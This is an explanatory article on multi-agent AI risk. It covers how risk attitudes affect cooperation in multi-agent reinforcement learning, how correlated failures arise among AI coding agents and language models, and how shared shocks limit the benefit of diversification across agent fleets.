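Suppose two agents each choose between a joint task and working alone. The table shows the agent's own pay.

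| | Partner joins | Partner works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agent joins | 10 | 0 |
| Agent works alone | 4 | 4 |

If the partner joins on 90% of runs, joining pays 9 on average. But it pays 0 on the worst 10% of runs, so an agent that judges by those runs works alone for a certain 4. Two such agents collect 8 between them, when they could have had 20. The more cautious an agent is, the more reliable its partner has to be:

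| How the agent judges joining | Partner must join on at least |
|---|---|
| Average over the best 25% of runs | 10% of runs |
| Average over all runs | 40% |
| Average over the worst 50% | 70% |
| Average over the worst 10% | 94% |

An agent's caution about its teammate can also be self-fulfilling. Once the agent works alone, its teammate has good reason to do the same, even if the teammate is risk-neutral.

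Working alone out of caution about teammates lowers the team's average earnings but doesn't raise its tail risk. If each of two agents independently joins on 90% of runs, the team earns 17 on average and 4 on its worst 10% of runs. If both always work alone, the team earns 8 every time, so its worst runs are better. Diversification, by contrast, could make joint failures more common.

Caution about teammates raises tail risk if the joint task is a safety measure. Suppose the task is an inspection, and a fault costs the hospital 100 on 4% of runs unless both robots take part. If the robots consider only their own payoffs, the hospital's CVaR at 5% rises from about 11 when each joins on 90% of runs to 72 when caution leads both to work alone.

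### Two risk levels

DRIMA, the 2022 method that doesn't guarantee RIGM for CVaR, has separate risk levels for the environment and for teammates (the cooperative risk level). According to the talk slides by Son, Kim and colleagues, DRIMA's joint estimate of the team's return uses the environmental risk level. This estimate takes every agent's action as input, so the remaining randomness comes mainly from the environment. The estimate built from the agents' utilities uses the cooperative risk level, because each utility depends on only one agent's action and the teammates' choices are still uncertain.

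In the joint-work game, the payoff is certain once both actions are known. The environmental risk level therefore has no effect, and the cooperative risk level determines whether an agent joins.

According to Ghaemi and colleagues, DRIMA did best when agents were optimistic about teammates and neutral about the environment. Son and colleagues' explanation is that teammates, unlike the environment, can adapt for the good of the team. DRIMA's gains over earlier methods were significant in StarCraft battles where agents explored heavily during training, and in battles with a tempting but inferior strategy. It also continued to perform well when some agents acted randomly or adversarially at test time. Like the other StarCraft results, these provide little evidence about rare disasters.

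Optimism may be most useful early in training. *Toward Risk-based Optimistic Exploration for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a one-decision game in which the team earns its maximum reward of 8 only if all agents choose the first action. On average, that action is worth −56 to an agent, while the third action is worth −26. Agents with standard random exploration ended up with a reward of 5, while agents that averaged the upper quarter of their estimated returns reached 8 more often. According to the paper, constant optimism fails in longer tasks, so its method starts with the upper quarter and gradually widens the range to the whole distribution.

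### Optimism as a risk measure

Earlier methods made agents optimistic through ad hoc rules, such as learning more slowly from bad results than from good ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, derive optimism from a risk measure instead. They evaluate a policy $\pi$ as if the agents could shift towards better actions, at a penalty for moving away from $\pi$. If the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, the value of a situation $s$ is

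$$V(s) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[e^{\beta Q(s,a)}\big],$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the value of joint action $a$ and a larger $\beta$ means more optimism. We can apply the same formula to one agent's pay in the joint-work game. If the partner joins on 30% of runs, joining pays 3 on average, which is less than 4. With $\beta$ = 0.1, its optimistic value is 4.16, so the agent joins.

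The main formal result is a policy-gradient theorem, which gives the direction in which to adjust a policy's parameters $\theta$:

$$\nabla_\theta V(s_0) = \frac{1}{\beta(1-\gamma)}\sum_{s,a} d^{\hat\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{\beta A(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s).$$

Here $A(s,a)$ is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and $d^{\hat\pi}(s)$ is how often the agents would visit $s$ under the optimistic policy $\hat\pi$. The exponential gives much more weight to actions that turn out well. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the formula becomes the ordinary policy gradient.

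The value is optimistic only about actions, because $Q$ takes an ordinary average over what the environment does next. This matches the combination that worked best for DRIMA. However, Zhang and colleagues derive their sample-based algorithm for deterministic environments. In a random environment, the algorithm's update would also inflate the value of lucky transitions.

Optimism doesn't remove bad equilibria. In the joint-work game, both agents working alone is a Nash equilibrium, because neither gains by being the only one to switch. Zhang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a policy without randomness is a resting point of their method exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium. Optimism can therefore lead agents to the better equilibrium while their choices are still partly random, but not once both have settled on working alone.

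In a test on a small grid, two agents earned the most by meeting at one location, but received a penalty of 10 if one of them strayed to a neighbouring one. Risk-neutral learners mostly settled at a safer location that earned less, while optimistic learners found the best one. The gains from optimism were small in a second task, in which two agents balanced a ball on a table. Over ten training runs, the best optimistic setting averaged 169.2, compared with 167.9 for an older optimistic method and 167.1 for ordinary Q-learning. Both differences are about one and a half standard errors, so chance could explain them.

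### The price of paranoia

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies stag hunts, which are games with the same structure as the joint-work game. It defines the price of paranoia as the total payoff from cooperation divided by the total when everyone plays safe. In our game, it is 20/8 = 2.5.

Let $r_c$ be the pay when both join, $r_h$ the pay for working alone and $r_s$ the pay for joining alone. A risk-neutral agent joins if its partner joins with probability at least

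$$p^* = \frac{r_h - r_s}{r_c - r_s},$$

which is 40% here. If exploration pushes the partner below this threshold, the agent learns to work alone, which pushes the partner further down.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that caution about returns raises the threshold. They use entropic value at risk, an upper bound on CVaR, and approximate it by subtracting $\beta$ standard deviations from the mean, so a positive $\beta$ means caution. With $\beta$ = 1, the threshold in our game doubles to 80%, because a partner that joins on 80% of runs gives a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 4. Their printed formula for the increase contains a stray division by $r_c - r_s$, but the threshold rises with or without the approximation, because working alone has no risk and caution can only make joining look worse.

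They propose making the learning updates cautious instead of the returns. Their algorithm, RATTL, keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often the partner joins. When the agent joins, RATTL multiplies the resulting policy update by

$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}.$$

An unpredictable partner therefore has less influence on what the agent learns. The effect is mild with $\beta$ = 1, since the factor never falls below 0.8.

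The condition in Ganguly and colleagues' proof sketch implies that this lowers the threshold only if the agent's baseline, its average recent reward, is higher than the reward for working alone. They state more broadly that it lowers the threshold in any symmetric coordination game. In our game with $\beta$ = 1, a baseline of 9 lowers the threshold from 40% to about 30%, but a baseline of 3 raises it to about 42%. RATTL may therefore help agents keep cooperating, but it shouldn't help them start.

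In the main experiment, RATTL with $\beta$ = 1 learned to cooperate stably, while PPO, a standard risk-neutral method, chose the joint action about 63% of the time. RATTL earned roughly 54% of the best possible total and PPO earned 47%. With $\beta$ = −1, which amplifies the updates, the agent mostly worked alone and earned 24%. But the opponent drew its strategy at random and didn't learn, so the experiment doesn't test the problem that motivates the paper, which is two learners destabilising each other.

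Another experiment compared risk attitudes when the partner's behaviour was 40% noise. Cooperation fell to about 50% for the risk-averse agents but stayed above 90% for the risk-neutral and risk-seeking ones. This fits the theorem but is hard to reconcile with the main experiment, because Ganguly and colleagues call $\beta$ = 1 risk-seeking there and risk-averse here.

### When caution makes agents do more

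Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In their games, all agents share a reward but each pays for its own effort, so an agent may be tempted to leave the work to others. Each agent prepares for its partners to behave somewhat worse than they actually do. If $x_i$ is agent $i$'s strategy, $x_{-i}$ the strategies of the others and $U_i$ the agent's expected pay, the agent maximises

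$$\min_p\Big\{U_i(x_i,p) + \frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,x_{-i})\Big\} + \epsilon\,\mathrm{Entropy}(x_i).$$

The minimum is over imagined strategies $p$ for the partners. A larger $\tau$ reduces the penalty for imagining bad behaviour, so the agent is more cautious. The entropy term rewards random choice, which models bounded rationality, where the agent usually but not always picks better actions. If every agent's strategy is optimal in this sense given the others', the agents are in a risk-averse quantal response equilibrium.

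One example has two robots pushing an object towards a target. Both lose half the square of the remaining distance, and each also loses half the square of its own force. Let $k$ be $\tau$ times the variance of a robot's force, which must be below 1. At equilibrium, each robot provides on average a share $1/(3-k)$ of the force needed. (The paper's formula has twice this $k$, apparently a slip, since the robots could then overshoot.)

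| Caution $k$ | Total force, share of what is needed | Loss per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0.111 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.100 |
| Close to 1 | Close to 100% | Close to 0.125 |

The losses are measured in squared distance to the target and exclude random variation, which adds the same amount to each row. Some caution makes both robots better off, but too much makes them work harder than the result is worth. Qu and colleagues prove more generally that, in quadratic games like this one, the shared reward always rises with caution.

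Caution has opposite effects in the two games because one agent's effort changes the value of the other's differently in each. When robots push an object, one robot can make up for a weak partner, so a robot that worries about its partner pushes harder. In the joint-work game, effort is wasted unless the partner also joins, so the same worry makes an agent withdraw.

Qu and colleagues also prove that enough caution limits free-riding. In a symmetric two-player game, the players' expected effort costs at equilibrium differ by at most $\delta$ if $\tau$ exceeds $C/\delta^2$, where $C$ is a constant that depends on the game and on $\epsilon$. The theorem bounds only the difference in effort costs, so two agents that both do nothing also satisfy it.

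In experiments, agents trained to be cautious about their teammates worked more reliably with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with independent PPO, which tended to learn to free-ride. A small preliminary test with language models suggested the same benefit. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that caution lowered performance in some games.

### Equilibria that a program can compute

Nash equilibria are hard to compute in general, and a game may have several. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two players earn 1 if both choose the first action, $\alpha$ if both choose the second, and 0 otherwise. A program that selects the better equilibrium switches from one action to the other as $\alpha$ passes 1, so a tiny estimation error can completely change the policy.

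Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi introduced the risk-averse quantal response equilibrium and showed that a program can compute it if the players are risk-averse and random enough. They give each of the $n$ players an imaginary adversary with opposed interests, which makes a game with $2n$ players. Games between opponents are comparatively easy to solve, and the real players affect one another only through the penalty for imagining behaviour far from their actual strategies. Roughly, more risk aversion makes this penalty smaller and more randomness makes responses smoother, so simple learning rules that adjust to past results can find the equilibrium.

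An equilibrium that is easy to compute may still be a bad one. The joint-work game with $\epsilon$ = 3 has exactly one equilibrium at every level of caution. In it, each agent joins on 78% of runs if risk-neutral, 46% if $\tau$ is 0.1, and 26% if $\tau$ is 0.5.

Gonzales and colleagues extend the method to tasks with many steps and arbitrarily many situations. They assume that rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features, and their algorithm learns the weights. Like DRIMA, it treats risk from teammates separately from risk from the environment, since teammates' policies change during training while the environment's rules stay the same.

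They prove a bound on regret, which here is the most that any agent could have gained in each episode by switching to its best response, summed over $K$ training episodes. Apart from approximation errors, the bound grows roughly as $\sqrt{K}$, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. The bound depends on the number of features but not on the number of situations. They also prove that small errors in the estimated payoffs cause only proportionally small changes in the equilibrium, and that more caution makes the equilibrium more stable.

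The experiments show that this stability can reduce a team's return. In a stag hunt on a grid, less cautious teams cooperated and earned about 60, while the most cautious settled on the safe option and earned about 20. The cautious teams kept nearly all of their return when a partner misbehaved, but a less cautious team that lost half of its return would still earn about 30.

Gonzales and colleagues found better results for caution in Overcooked, a game in which two agents cook and deliver soup. With familiar partners, all levels of caution gave similar returns. When the partner took a fixed, unhelpful action 30% of the time, moderately cautious agents kept 60–80% of their return, while risk-neutral agents and those trained for Nash equilibria kept less than 40%.

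### Whose performance counts?

Agents in the same system may have different attitudes to risk, which makes it harder to judge whether a learning algorithm works. *Taming Equilibrium Bias in Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Fei and Xu, 2024) studies agents that each maximise $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta R}]$, where $R$ is the agent's total reward. An agent is cautious if $\beta$ is negative and risk-seeking if it is positive.

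The usual regret takes the largest shortfall of any agent in each episode and adds these up. Fei and Xu prove that in some games no algorithm can keep this total below a level proportional to

$$\Phi_H(\beta) = \frac{e^{|\beta| H}-1}{|\beta| H},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $\beta$ belongs to the most risk-sensitive agent. For ten steps, the factor is about 1.7 if $\beta$ is ±0.1 and about 2,200 if it is ±1. If one agent of each kind is present, an algorithm can neglect the mildly sensitive agent and still look nearly optimal, because the standard allows for the other agent's much harder problem. In Fei and Xu's example, the agents don't even affect one another, and learning separately would serve the neglected ones far better.

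Risk-balanced regret divides each agent's shortfall by a factor specific to that agent, then takes the largest result. The paper that introduces this measure also gives an algorithm that comes close to the best possible rate under it.

The balanced measure can allow highly sensitive agents very large shortfalls. With a balanced tolerance of 0.01 per episode, the agent with a factor of 2,200 may fall short by 22, even though Fei and Xu cap rewards at 1 per step, or 10 per episode. Neither measure tracks team risk, since both compare each agent's result with what it could achieve by changing only its own policy.

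### Choosing an attitude to teammates

Optimism is easiest to justify when agents share a reward and make mistakes mainly because they are exploring. It is riskier when goals conflict, because a partner may gain by letting an optimistic agent down. Zhang and colleagues assume identical rewards, so their results don't cover conflicting goals.

Partners can also fail in practice. Slumbers, Mguni and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Managing Risk in Multi-Agent Systems* that safe agents must account for the risks from other agents' actions, such as crashes when humans and AI systems share the road.

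Suppose joining alone damages a robot, for a reward of −100, and its partner fails to join on 1% of runs. The average reward for joining is still 8.9, but the average over the worst 5% of runs is −12. If the partner fails to join only because it is exploring, the failures stop after training, and a robot that works alone gives up 6 on every run for no benefit. If breakdowns cause the failures, the danger is permanent and caution may be worth the lower average reward.

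The robot's own record looks the same whether its teammate failed while exploring or broke down, but a central training program can tell these failures apart because it generates the exploration. It could leave exploratory failures out of its risk estimates and count breakdowns as part of the environment. Optimism about a teammate makes sense for choices the teammate can learn to improve, but not for breakdowns such as a flat battery.

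## How correlated are the failures of AI agents?

Engineers first studied correlated failures in programs written by people. For some safety-critical systems, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and takes a majority vote. Voting works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program without communicating, and found that the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents.

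### Forty-eight programs and a million inputs

The program decides whether to launch an interceptor by checking 15 conditions, many of them geometric, on a set of radar points. Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to five coding agents, which ran 23 models between them, and asked for versions in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 screening tests. The researchers then ran these 48 on a million random inputs, counting a failure whenever any of a program's 241 output bits differed from a reference program's.

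The test for independence starts from each program's own failure rate $p_i$. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \ne i} (1-p_j).$$

For a million inputs, this predicts 115.36 coincident failures. There were 429, which is 3.7 times the prediction and 29 standard deviations above it.

Even this ratio understates the overlap, because an input counts once whether two or twenty programs fail on it. The published totals imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that two others shared 10 failures. One very poor program, with 10,469 failures, also accounts for most of the 115 coincidences expected if failures were independent. Without that program, the expected number would fall to about 31, but the observed number would still be 429.

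Most of the faulty programs failed on two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which gave the wrong answer for obtuse triangles because a smaller circle also contains the points. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and this one looks like a mathematical mistake on a hard part. Two other conditions were ambiguous about how to compare angles very close to a threshold, but they caused errors in far fewer programs.

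Changing the programming language or the agent reduced the overlap only a little. The table covers pairs in which both programs failed at least once.

| Pair of programs | Number of pairs | Failed on exactly the same inputs | Zero or negative correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same language | 64 | 63% | 25% |
| Different languages | 146 | 55% | 27% |
| Same agent | 52 | 65% | 12% |
| Different agents | 158 | 55% | 32% |

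The table leaves out the 27 programs that never failed, including all 11 written by OpenAI's Codex. So the choice of agent affected whether a program had faults more than it affected whether those faults were unusual. The study doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the agent running it.

### Majority votes of three

Ron and colleagues also tested every possible group of three programs, with each group deciding by majority vote.

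| Failures per million inputs | Single programs | Groups of three |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 387.44 | 130.99 |
| 95th percentile | 429 | 419 |
| 99th percentile | 6,004 | 419 |
| Maximum | 10,469 | 419 |
| Share with no failures | 56% | 68% |

Of the 17,296 groups, 11,844 had no failures, but 10,296 of these contained at least two programs that never failed, so the vote couldn't be wrong. Only the other 1,548 succeeded because their members failed on different inputs.

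Every group with at least two of the 18 programs that shared the fault failed on 419 inputs, the most of any group. These groups made up 31% of the total. If three programs with 419 failures each had failed independently, their vote would have been wrong on about one in two million inputs.

Voting still helped against very bad programs. For a system picked at random, the CVaR of the failure count at 5% fell from about 4,800 for single programs to 419 for groups of three. But the chance of picking a system with 100 or more failures fell only from 40% to 31%, because voting protects against a fault that only one member has but not one that most members share.

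These results come from one specification, with one program per combination of agent, model and language. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three prompt styles. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. That share fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model, 37% when they were in the same language, and 42% when they used the same prompt style, so using different models helped most.

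On edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size, 72% of program pairs shared significantly more failures than expected, compared with 66% on ordinary tests. This is a bad sign for tail risk, but some of the overlap may reflect difficult tests, because the comparison assumes that all tests within a category are equally hard.

Programs that failed on different tests often had the same underlying fault. For one problem, Nogueira and colleagues found 16 patterns of failure among 34 faulty programs, most of which came from a single mistaken approach. Test results can therefore make a group of programs look more diverse than it is.

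### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied many more models, using multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they calculated how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This measure excludes the agreement between accurate models that comes from both being right.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement by chance |
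|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Chance agreement is lower on HuggingFace because most of its questions have ten options. Almost every pair of models agreed more than chance would predict. When both were wrong, one model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

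Models from the same developer agreed 2 percentage points more on Helm and 7 points more on HuggingFace. A shared architecture added another 8 points on HuggingFace. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more on Helm, and about 5 points more on HuggingFace, than two models of average accuracy. Using models from different companies therefore gives less diversity than one might expect, especially if a team uses only the most accurate ones.

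A pair of more accurate models may still have fewer joint errors, even if their errors are more alike, because each model makes fewer errors. For a team like the hospital's, which suffers a loss only when both members fail, the relevant measure is the rate of joint failure. If the members vote or check each other, identical errors are worse because they look like confirmation.

In Nogueira and colleagues' coding tests, by contrast, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. This result doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier one, which concerns whether two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The coding result concerns whether programs fail on the same tests.

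Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms each interviewed the quarter of applicants that a randomly chosen model ranked highest. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been random. All the firms were filling the same job, so some of these applicants may have been unsuitable and correctly rejected by every firm.

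### A vote among fifteen models

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

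Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that voting doesn't help because the models fail together. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models and their average score of about 75%. It also gave the weakest models as much weight as the strongest. But correlated errors clearly lowered the vote's accuracy a lot, since 15 models with these scores and independent errors would have reached more than 98% by voting. Using the best model instead requires already knowing which one it is.

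Models of similar ability answered most alike, regardless of who developed them. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Some of the shared errors came from the questions. Two of the ten hardest questions were about a document that the models didn't receive, and one was about a court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Another had an answer option that contained "thirty percent (10%)". Still, the vote was wrong on about 48 questions, so the ten hardest can explain only some of those errors.

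### How much of the correlation comes from the questions?

Even models with nothing in common would tend to fail together on hard questions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) adjusts for question difficulty in a test of ten language models judging other models' answers. The adjustment lowered the average correlation between the judges' errors from 0.206 to 0.111, so nearly half of the correlation came from some questions being harder than others.

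Some wrong answers are also more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, used other models' responses to estimate how tempting each question's wrong answers were, and corrected for it. Across 38 models and ten benchmarks, pairs of models still agreed on wrong answers more than expected, by about 14% of the maximum possible excess. The excess was about half as large for the pairs whose writing patterns differed most on unrelated open-ended prompts. But the correction uses each model's overall error rate, so some of the remaining excess may arise because the same questions are hard for both models.

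Correlations between numerical errors can be especially misleading. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and reports an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. But two forecasters who gave every yes-or-no event a probability of 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because their forecasts and the outcomes would be identical for each event. The human figures also come from another study, so part of the gap may be due to different questions.

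The test setup can create correlation too. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found no detectable tendency for one model to get particular questions wrong together when its answers were drawn independently. The tendency appeared when all the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of example answers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces some of the correlation between copies of a model to the version of the prompt they shared. Such correlation is a nuisance in a benchmark, but it adds real risk to a deployed team whose members share a prompt.

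Difficulty and setup don't seem to explain all of the correlation. In the same study of small models, 15 models estimated rough quantities, and their errors tended to go in the same direction on the same questions, with a correlation of about 0.65. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of about 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, we would expect this on less than one item. In half of these unanimous errors, the judges wrongly called something a contradiction, which suggests a shared tendency.

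Whether the models or the questions cause joint failures often makes no difference to a team's risk. The cause does matter for choosing a remedy, because replacing one model with another can help only if the new model isn't prone to failing on the same cases.

### Why a model adopts errors like its own

In the studies so far, each model answered alone. Agents in a team also see one another's answers, and this can turn one agent's error into a joint failure. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, studied how a model responds to a suggested answer. They describe the result as

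$$p(y) \propto q(y)^{w}\, e^{\phi(y)},$$

where $q(y)$ is the probability the model gave to answer $y$ before the suggestion, $w$ is the weight it keeps on that earlier opinion, and $\phi$ is a boost for the suggested answer.

Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 30%, its most likely wrong answer 40% and an unusual wrong answer 0.01%. Let $w$ be 0.5, and let the boost multiply the suggested answer's weight by five. If a teammate suggests the most likely wrong answer, that answer becomes almost six times as likely as the right one. If the teammate suggests the unusual answer instead, the right answer is still about eleven times as likely as the unusual one. The results differ because the model gave the first wrong answer a much higher probability before the boost.

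Kawada and Kellis asked nine models the same arithmetic questions many times to find each model's most common wrong answer to each question. They then showed the model that answer as if it came from a tool or a user, and did the same with other wrong answers that were similarly far from the correct one. Gemma-4-31B adopted its own most common wrong answer 65% of the time and the other wrong answers 6% of the time. For two Llama models with 70 billion parameters, the rates were 99% and about 65%. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since the models often favoured the wrong answer before seeing the suggestion.

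A careful reasoner would give little weight to agreement from a teammate that runs on the same model, because the two probably make the same mistakes. The models did discount exact repetitions of a message, and a second message that agreed with the first had less effect. But Kawada and Kellis warn that agents with the same model family or data source may provide much less independent information than one would expect from their number.

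Models sometimes adopt errors they are able to spot. When asked to check solutions to logic puzzles, most of the models correctly rejected at least 90% of the invalid ones. When given the same solutions as suggestions, the models adopted 93–100% of the ones they had rejected. A team might therefore do better to have the reviewer judge a proposed answer in a separate step, with a program enforcing the verdict, than to show the reviewer the proposed answer and ask for its own.

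The experiments used open-weight models and artificial tasks with known answers. Kawada and Kellis say that no one has measured how often these failures occur in deployed scientific systems or how severe they are.

### Evidence from agents in use

Agents can also act alike without sharing answers. Ross, So and colleagues (*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, 2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that a gap between price and true value could explain. The remaining trades were more strongly correlated among more capable models, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the 21 pairs of models all come from the same seven models, and the remaining trades weren't necessarily mistakes.

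In simulated markets, traders run by these models usually kept prices close to the true value. When every trader received the same false commentary saying the asset was overvalued, pricing errors rose to five to seven times the baseline. Each market used copies of a single model, so the experiment doesn't show whether a mix of models would have resisted the false commentary.

There is much less evidence from real deployments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, warned that agents with the same base model or tools may have correlated failures, but called the evidence from deployed systems limited. Newer work has added little. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses 22 incidents over eight weeks in one continuously running agent system and finds the same kinds of fault in unrelated components. This is evidence that faults recur, but the paper doesn't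 compare the number of joint failures with the number expected if failures were independent.

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) describes another study in which three agents made joint errors 3.53 times as often as independence would predict. Those agents were older kinds of machine-learning programs working on existing datasets, and the study didn't test the effect of sharing a model. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treated detecting compounding failures as an unsolved problem that no single party could solve alone.

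A company could measure some of this itself. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes a ratio for an agent that writes code and another that checks it:

$$\frac{\text{share of tasks with a flaw that escapes the checker}}{\text{share of tasks with a flaw} \times \text{share of independently planted flaws the checker misses}}.$$

If the writer introduces a flaw in 10% of tasks and the checker misses 20% of planted flaws, independent failures would let flaws escape in 2% of tasks. If flaws actually escape in 6%, the ratio of observed to expected escapes is 3, and the checker misses 60% of its teammate's flaws. The planted flaws have to be about as hard to find as the real ones, or the ratio will partly measure the difference in difficulty. Ghanem notes that no one has yet directly measured joint failure across agents that build, defend and test the same software.

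## Does adding more agents dilute a shared failure?

If agents fail independently, a large fleet's average result varies less than a small one's, because only a few agents have bad luck on any given run. Insurers rely on this effect when they pool policies. But majority voting among AI programs improves reliability less than it would if their failures were independent, so adding agents leaves some of the risk in place. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) calculate how much risk remains as a fleet grows.

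### A shock that hits every agent

In their model, the harm that agent $k$ causes on a run has two parts:

$$L_k = M B + \xi_k.$$

The common shock $B$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. When $B = 1$, it adds harm $M$ to every agent. The shock could be a faulty update to a model that all the agents use. The noise $\xi_k$ has mean $\mu$ and is independent across agents.

In a large fleet the noise averages out to $\mu$. The average harm per agent is therefore close to $M+\mu$ when the shock occurs and close to $\mu$ otherwise. If the shock is rarer than the worst fraction $\alpha$, that fraction contains all the shock runs and some ordinary ones:

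$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\to\; \frac{p\,(M+\mu) + (\alpha-p)\,\mu}{\alpha} \;=\; \mu + \frac{Mp}{\alpha}.$$

Suppose a shared shock of size 100 occurs with probability 1%, and each agent's noise has a mean of 1. As the team grows, the CVaR of average harm per agent over the worst 5% of runs approaches 21, although the expected harm is only 2. Without the shock, the CVaR falls to the mean noise of 1.

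The table shows how quickly fleets approach these limits if the noise follows an exponential distribution.

| Agents | CVaR of average harm, with shock | CVaR of average harm, without shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.6 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 21.2 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 21 | 1 |

A large fleet removes three quarters of a single agent's CVaR without the shock but only about a tenth with it, and most of that smaller reduction comes from the first ten agents.

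These figures are averages per agent. If the agents divide a fixed amount of work, the total risk stays near 21 regardless of the number of agents. If each new agent takes on new work, the total grows with the number of agents, reaching about 2,100 for 100 agents.

VaR at the 5% level does not reflect the shock, because it is about 1 for a large fleet with or without it. Busse, Dacorogna and Kratz (2013), in *The impact of systemic risk on the diversification benefits*, found the same in a model of 10,000 insurance policies. The expected loss per policy was 10 in normal conditions and 30 in a crisis with a probability of 0.1%. Adding the crisis raised the cost of capital per policy from 0.037 to 0.323 when they measured risk by CVaR at the worst 1%, but lowered it slightly, from 0.032 to 0.029, when they used VaR.

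Nagaraj and Lee also simulated a fleet of customer-service agents, in which an attack can make an agent much more likely to take harmful actions. They calculated the capital needed to cover recoverable financial losses at the 99% level:

| Fleet | Capital per agent |
|---|---|
| One agent | $2,245 |
| 256 independent agents | $153 |
| 256 agents on one model | $782 |

The inputs are illustrative, so these figures are not estimates for any real fleet. Nagaraj and Lee say that agents sharing a model are nearly comonotone and therefore get no credit for diversification. But fully comonotone agents would need $2,245 each, and in this simulation pooling cut the capital per agent by 65%, even though sharing a model made the fleet about five times as expensive to cover as an independent one.

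### When agents copy one another

The agents in this model ignore each other. Nagaraj and Lee next let each agent add a share $\lambda$ of its peers' average harm to its own. Every agent's harm counts equally in its peers' averages, so the average of those averages is just the fleet's average $\bar L$. This gives

$$\bar L = MB + \bar\xi + \lambda \bar L, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar L = \frac{MB + \bar\xi}{1-\lambda}.$$

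If agents copy half of their peers' average, the CVaR in the example doubles from 21 to 42, and the expected harm doubles from 2 to 4. Constant copying amplifies a shock but doesn't create one, so without the shock, the average harm in a large fleet would be close to 2 on every run.

The result changes if agents copy more under stress. Suppose there is no common shock and every agent runs on a different model. The agents normally ignore each other, but in a stress state with a probability of 1%, $\lambda$ rises to 0.9. The mean noise is still 1, so the fleet's average harm is 1 on ordinary runs and $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ under stress. The CVaR at 5% is then

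$$\frac{1 \times 10 + 4 \times 1}{5} = 2.8,$$

compared with a mean of 1.09. Using different models doesn't remove this tail.

The agents share the stress state, which makes them all copy more at the same moment. It is in effect another common shock, acting through the agents' behaviour instead of their software, although Nagaraj and Lee describe this as common risk created out of nothing shared. Dividing the fleet into groups that face stress at different times would help, though a market-wide panic would still reach every group. In a simulation with somewhat different settings, 16 such groups reduced the gap between CVaR and mean by about 80%.

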